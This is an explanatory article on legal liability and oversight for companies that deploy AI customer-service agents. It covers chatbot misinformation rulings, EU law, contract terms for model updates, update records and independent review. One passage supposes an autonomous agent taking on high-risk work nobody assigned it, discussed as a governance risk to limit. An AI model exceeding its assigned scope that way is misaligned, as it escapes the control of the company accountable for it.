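Air Canada had to pay a customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, because its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given wrong information and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The link to the correct policy didn't excuse the airline, because Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another.

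A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the damages in this case were tiny for an airline, but an agent can repeat a mistake many times. If it made 300 false promises a month and each led to the same damages, the total would be about C$195,000 a month.

Later cases show that the outcome depends on who relied on the answer and why. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT came with warnings about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. A company that deploys a support agent is in a weaker position because it invites customers to rely on the agent for information about its policies, so a general warning that AI makes mistakes may not protect the company.

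Vendors can face claims too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against applicants to many employers. In July 2024, a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense. The case concerns discrimination law, so it gives limited guidance on vendors' liability for wrong answers.

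The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises from an update under its control. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but a customer whose only loss is a refund would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

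American Banker cites a 978% increase in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, and warns of gaps in standard insurance policies. That period begins before ChatGPT's release, so the percentage shows little about how often customers sue over wrong answers. It is still worth asking an insurer whether a policy covers an AI agent's false promises.

### Dividing the work between supplier, vendor and company

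Three businesses often stand behind one agent. A supplier makes the language model, a vendor builds the agent, and a company such as an airline uses it to serve customers. Each can see problems that the others can't:

| | Model's supplier | Agent's vendor | Company using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an update | Gives notice and describes known changes | Tests the whole agent and reports what got worse | Tests its own policies and riskiest requests |
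| Approval | Approves the model for general use | Approves the agent for release to its clients | Approves the agent for its own customers |
| Training data | Says whether it keeps or trains on conversations | Separates clients' data and respects their choices | Informs customers and handles objections |
| After release | Reports faults and keeps the old model available | Monitors the agent and can roll it back | Checks outcomes and compensates customers |

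The company can't hand all of its responsibility to the vendor. The Federal Reserve's guidance on conventional models recommends that banks validate and monitor vendors' products even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. An airline can do the same by testing its agent's answers, which doesn't require access to the weights.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, the company can become responsible for the provider's duties. The rule applies to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr gives the example of a company that builds a tool for filtering job applicants on top of a general chatbot. Similarly, a bank could become the provider of a high-risk system by changing a paragraph of its general support agent's instructions to have it assess loan applicants.

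Schnurr points out that this rule fits autonomous agents poorly, because an agent might start high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. A company can reduce this risk by limiting which tools and records the agent can use.

The contract matters most when the supplier changes the underlying model. Suppose the supplier gives 30 days' notice before it retires the old model. The vendor and the company need two weeks for offline tests, then three weeks for a live test that measures repeat contacts. These tests take 35 days, so the supplier retires the old model before the results arrive, and the company can't roll back to it. A notice period of 60 days would leave time to act on the results.

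The contract should also let the vendor stay on a fixed version of the model during that period and require it to tell the company when the version changes. If the supplier won't agree, the vendor can keep a tested alternative from another supplier or be ready to send risky requests to support workers.

### What an update record should contain

After a complaint, the company needs to establish which version of the agent gave the answer and why someone approved it. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, but a company shouldn't depend on its customers for evidence. Each update record should include:

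- the exact versions of the model, instructions, tools, search component and policy documents;
- what changed, why, and whether the change fell within a pre-approved plan;
- the source and dates of the training conversations, the legal basis for using them, and the number that engineers discarded, with reasons;
- the reward, including the weight on each satisfaction and accuracy signal;
- test results against the previous version and the frozen baseline, including anything that got worse;
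- the people who approved the update, any objections, and how the team answered them;
- the release dates, the share of customers at each stage, and the version to restore if something goes wrong;
- later evidence, such as repeat contacts, complaints and corrections to customers' accounts.

Objections are easy to leave out of the record because they look bad if the update fails, but without them nobody can learn whose warnings tend to be right.

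How long to keep the record depends on the law. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, and companies using those systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. American device makers must keep quality records for the device's expected life, and for at least two years after release. A travel company might keep its records until customers can no longer bring a claim. The record can identify conversations by a code, so the company can delete the conversations themselves sooner.

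### When independent review is worth the delay

An independent reviewer has less reason to excuse a bad result, but costs money and delays improvements. Suppose a review costs $15,000 and delays by one week an update worth $2,000 a week. Suppose also that one update in twenty has a serious fault that would be released without the review, and that the reviewer would catch half of these faults. The review then prevents a harmful release 2.5% of the time, so it pays for itself if a harmful release would cost more than $17,000 / 0.025, or $680,000.

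An update that lets the agent pay refunds could easily lead to a loss that large, while one that changes its greeting almost certainly couldn't. The calculation should include harm to customers as well as the company's own losses, because a customer stranded without a hotel room may never claim compensation.

Reviewing a plan instead of each update spreads the cost of review over all the updates the plan covers. A $60,000 review of a plan covering 26 updates would cost about $2,300 per update. If the plan's tests cause no extra delay, the review is worthwhile when a harmful release would cost more than about $185,000, even if the tests catch only a quarter of serious faults.

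The reviewer doesn't have to come from outside the company. The Federal Reserve's guidance treats the rigour of a validation as more important than the reviewers' position in the organisation, though it warns about conflicting incentives between developers and validators. Someone from the complaints department may be a better judge of a refund agent than an outside auditor who doesn't know the policy. That person's bonus shouldn't depend on the agent's customer satisfaction score or release date.

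Legal approval is not always independent either. For most systems in Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself under Article 43. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues also question whether several of the Act's procedures suit AI systems, arguing that relying on older product laws leads to risk categories that don't adequately reflect the risks of AI. A company choosing a vendor should therefore treat a certificate as only a starting point and ask for the test results as well.

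Some changes can't wait for review. If an agent is showing customers other people's bookings, engineers should be able to restore an old version or remove the agent's access immediately, and explain the decision afterwards. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows a model to be used before validation when the need is urgent, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. An emergency rule should cover only changes that reduce what the agent can do or return it to an approved version. Otherwise, teams will use the rule to avoid review.

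For updates under a pre-approved plan, a reviewer can check a random sample later. If engineers broke the plan in 5 of 26 updates, a reviewer who checks 6 at random has about a 76% chance of finding at least one violation. The engineers shouldn't know in advance which updates the reviewer will check.
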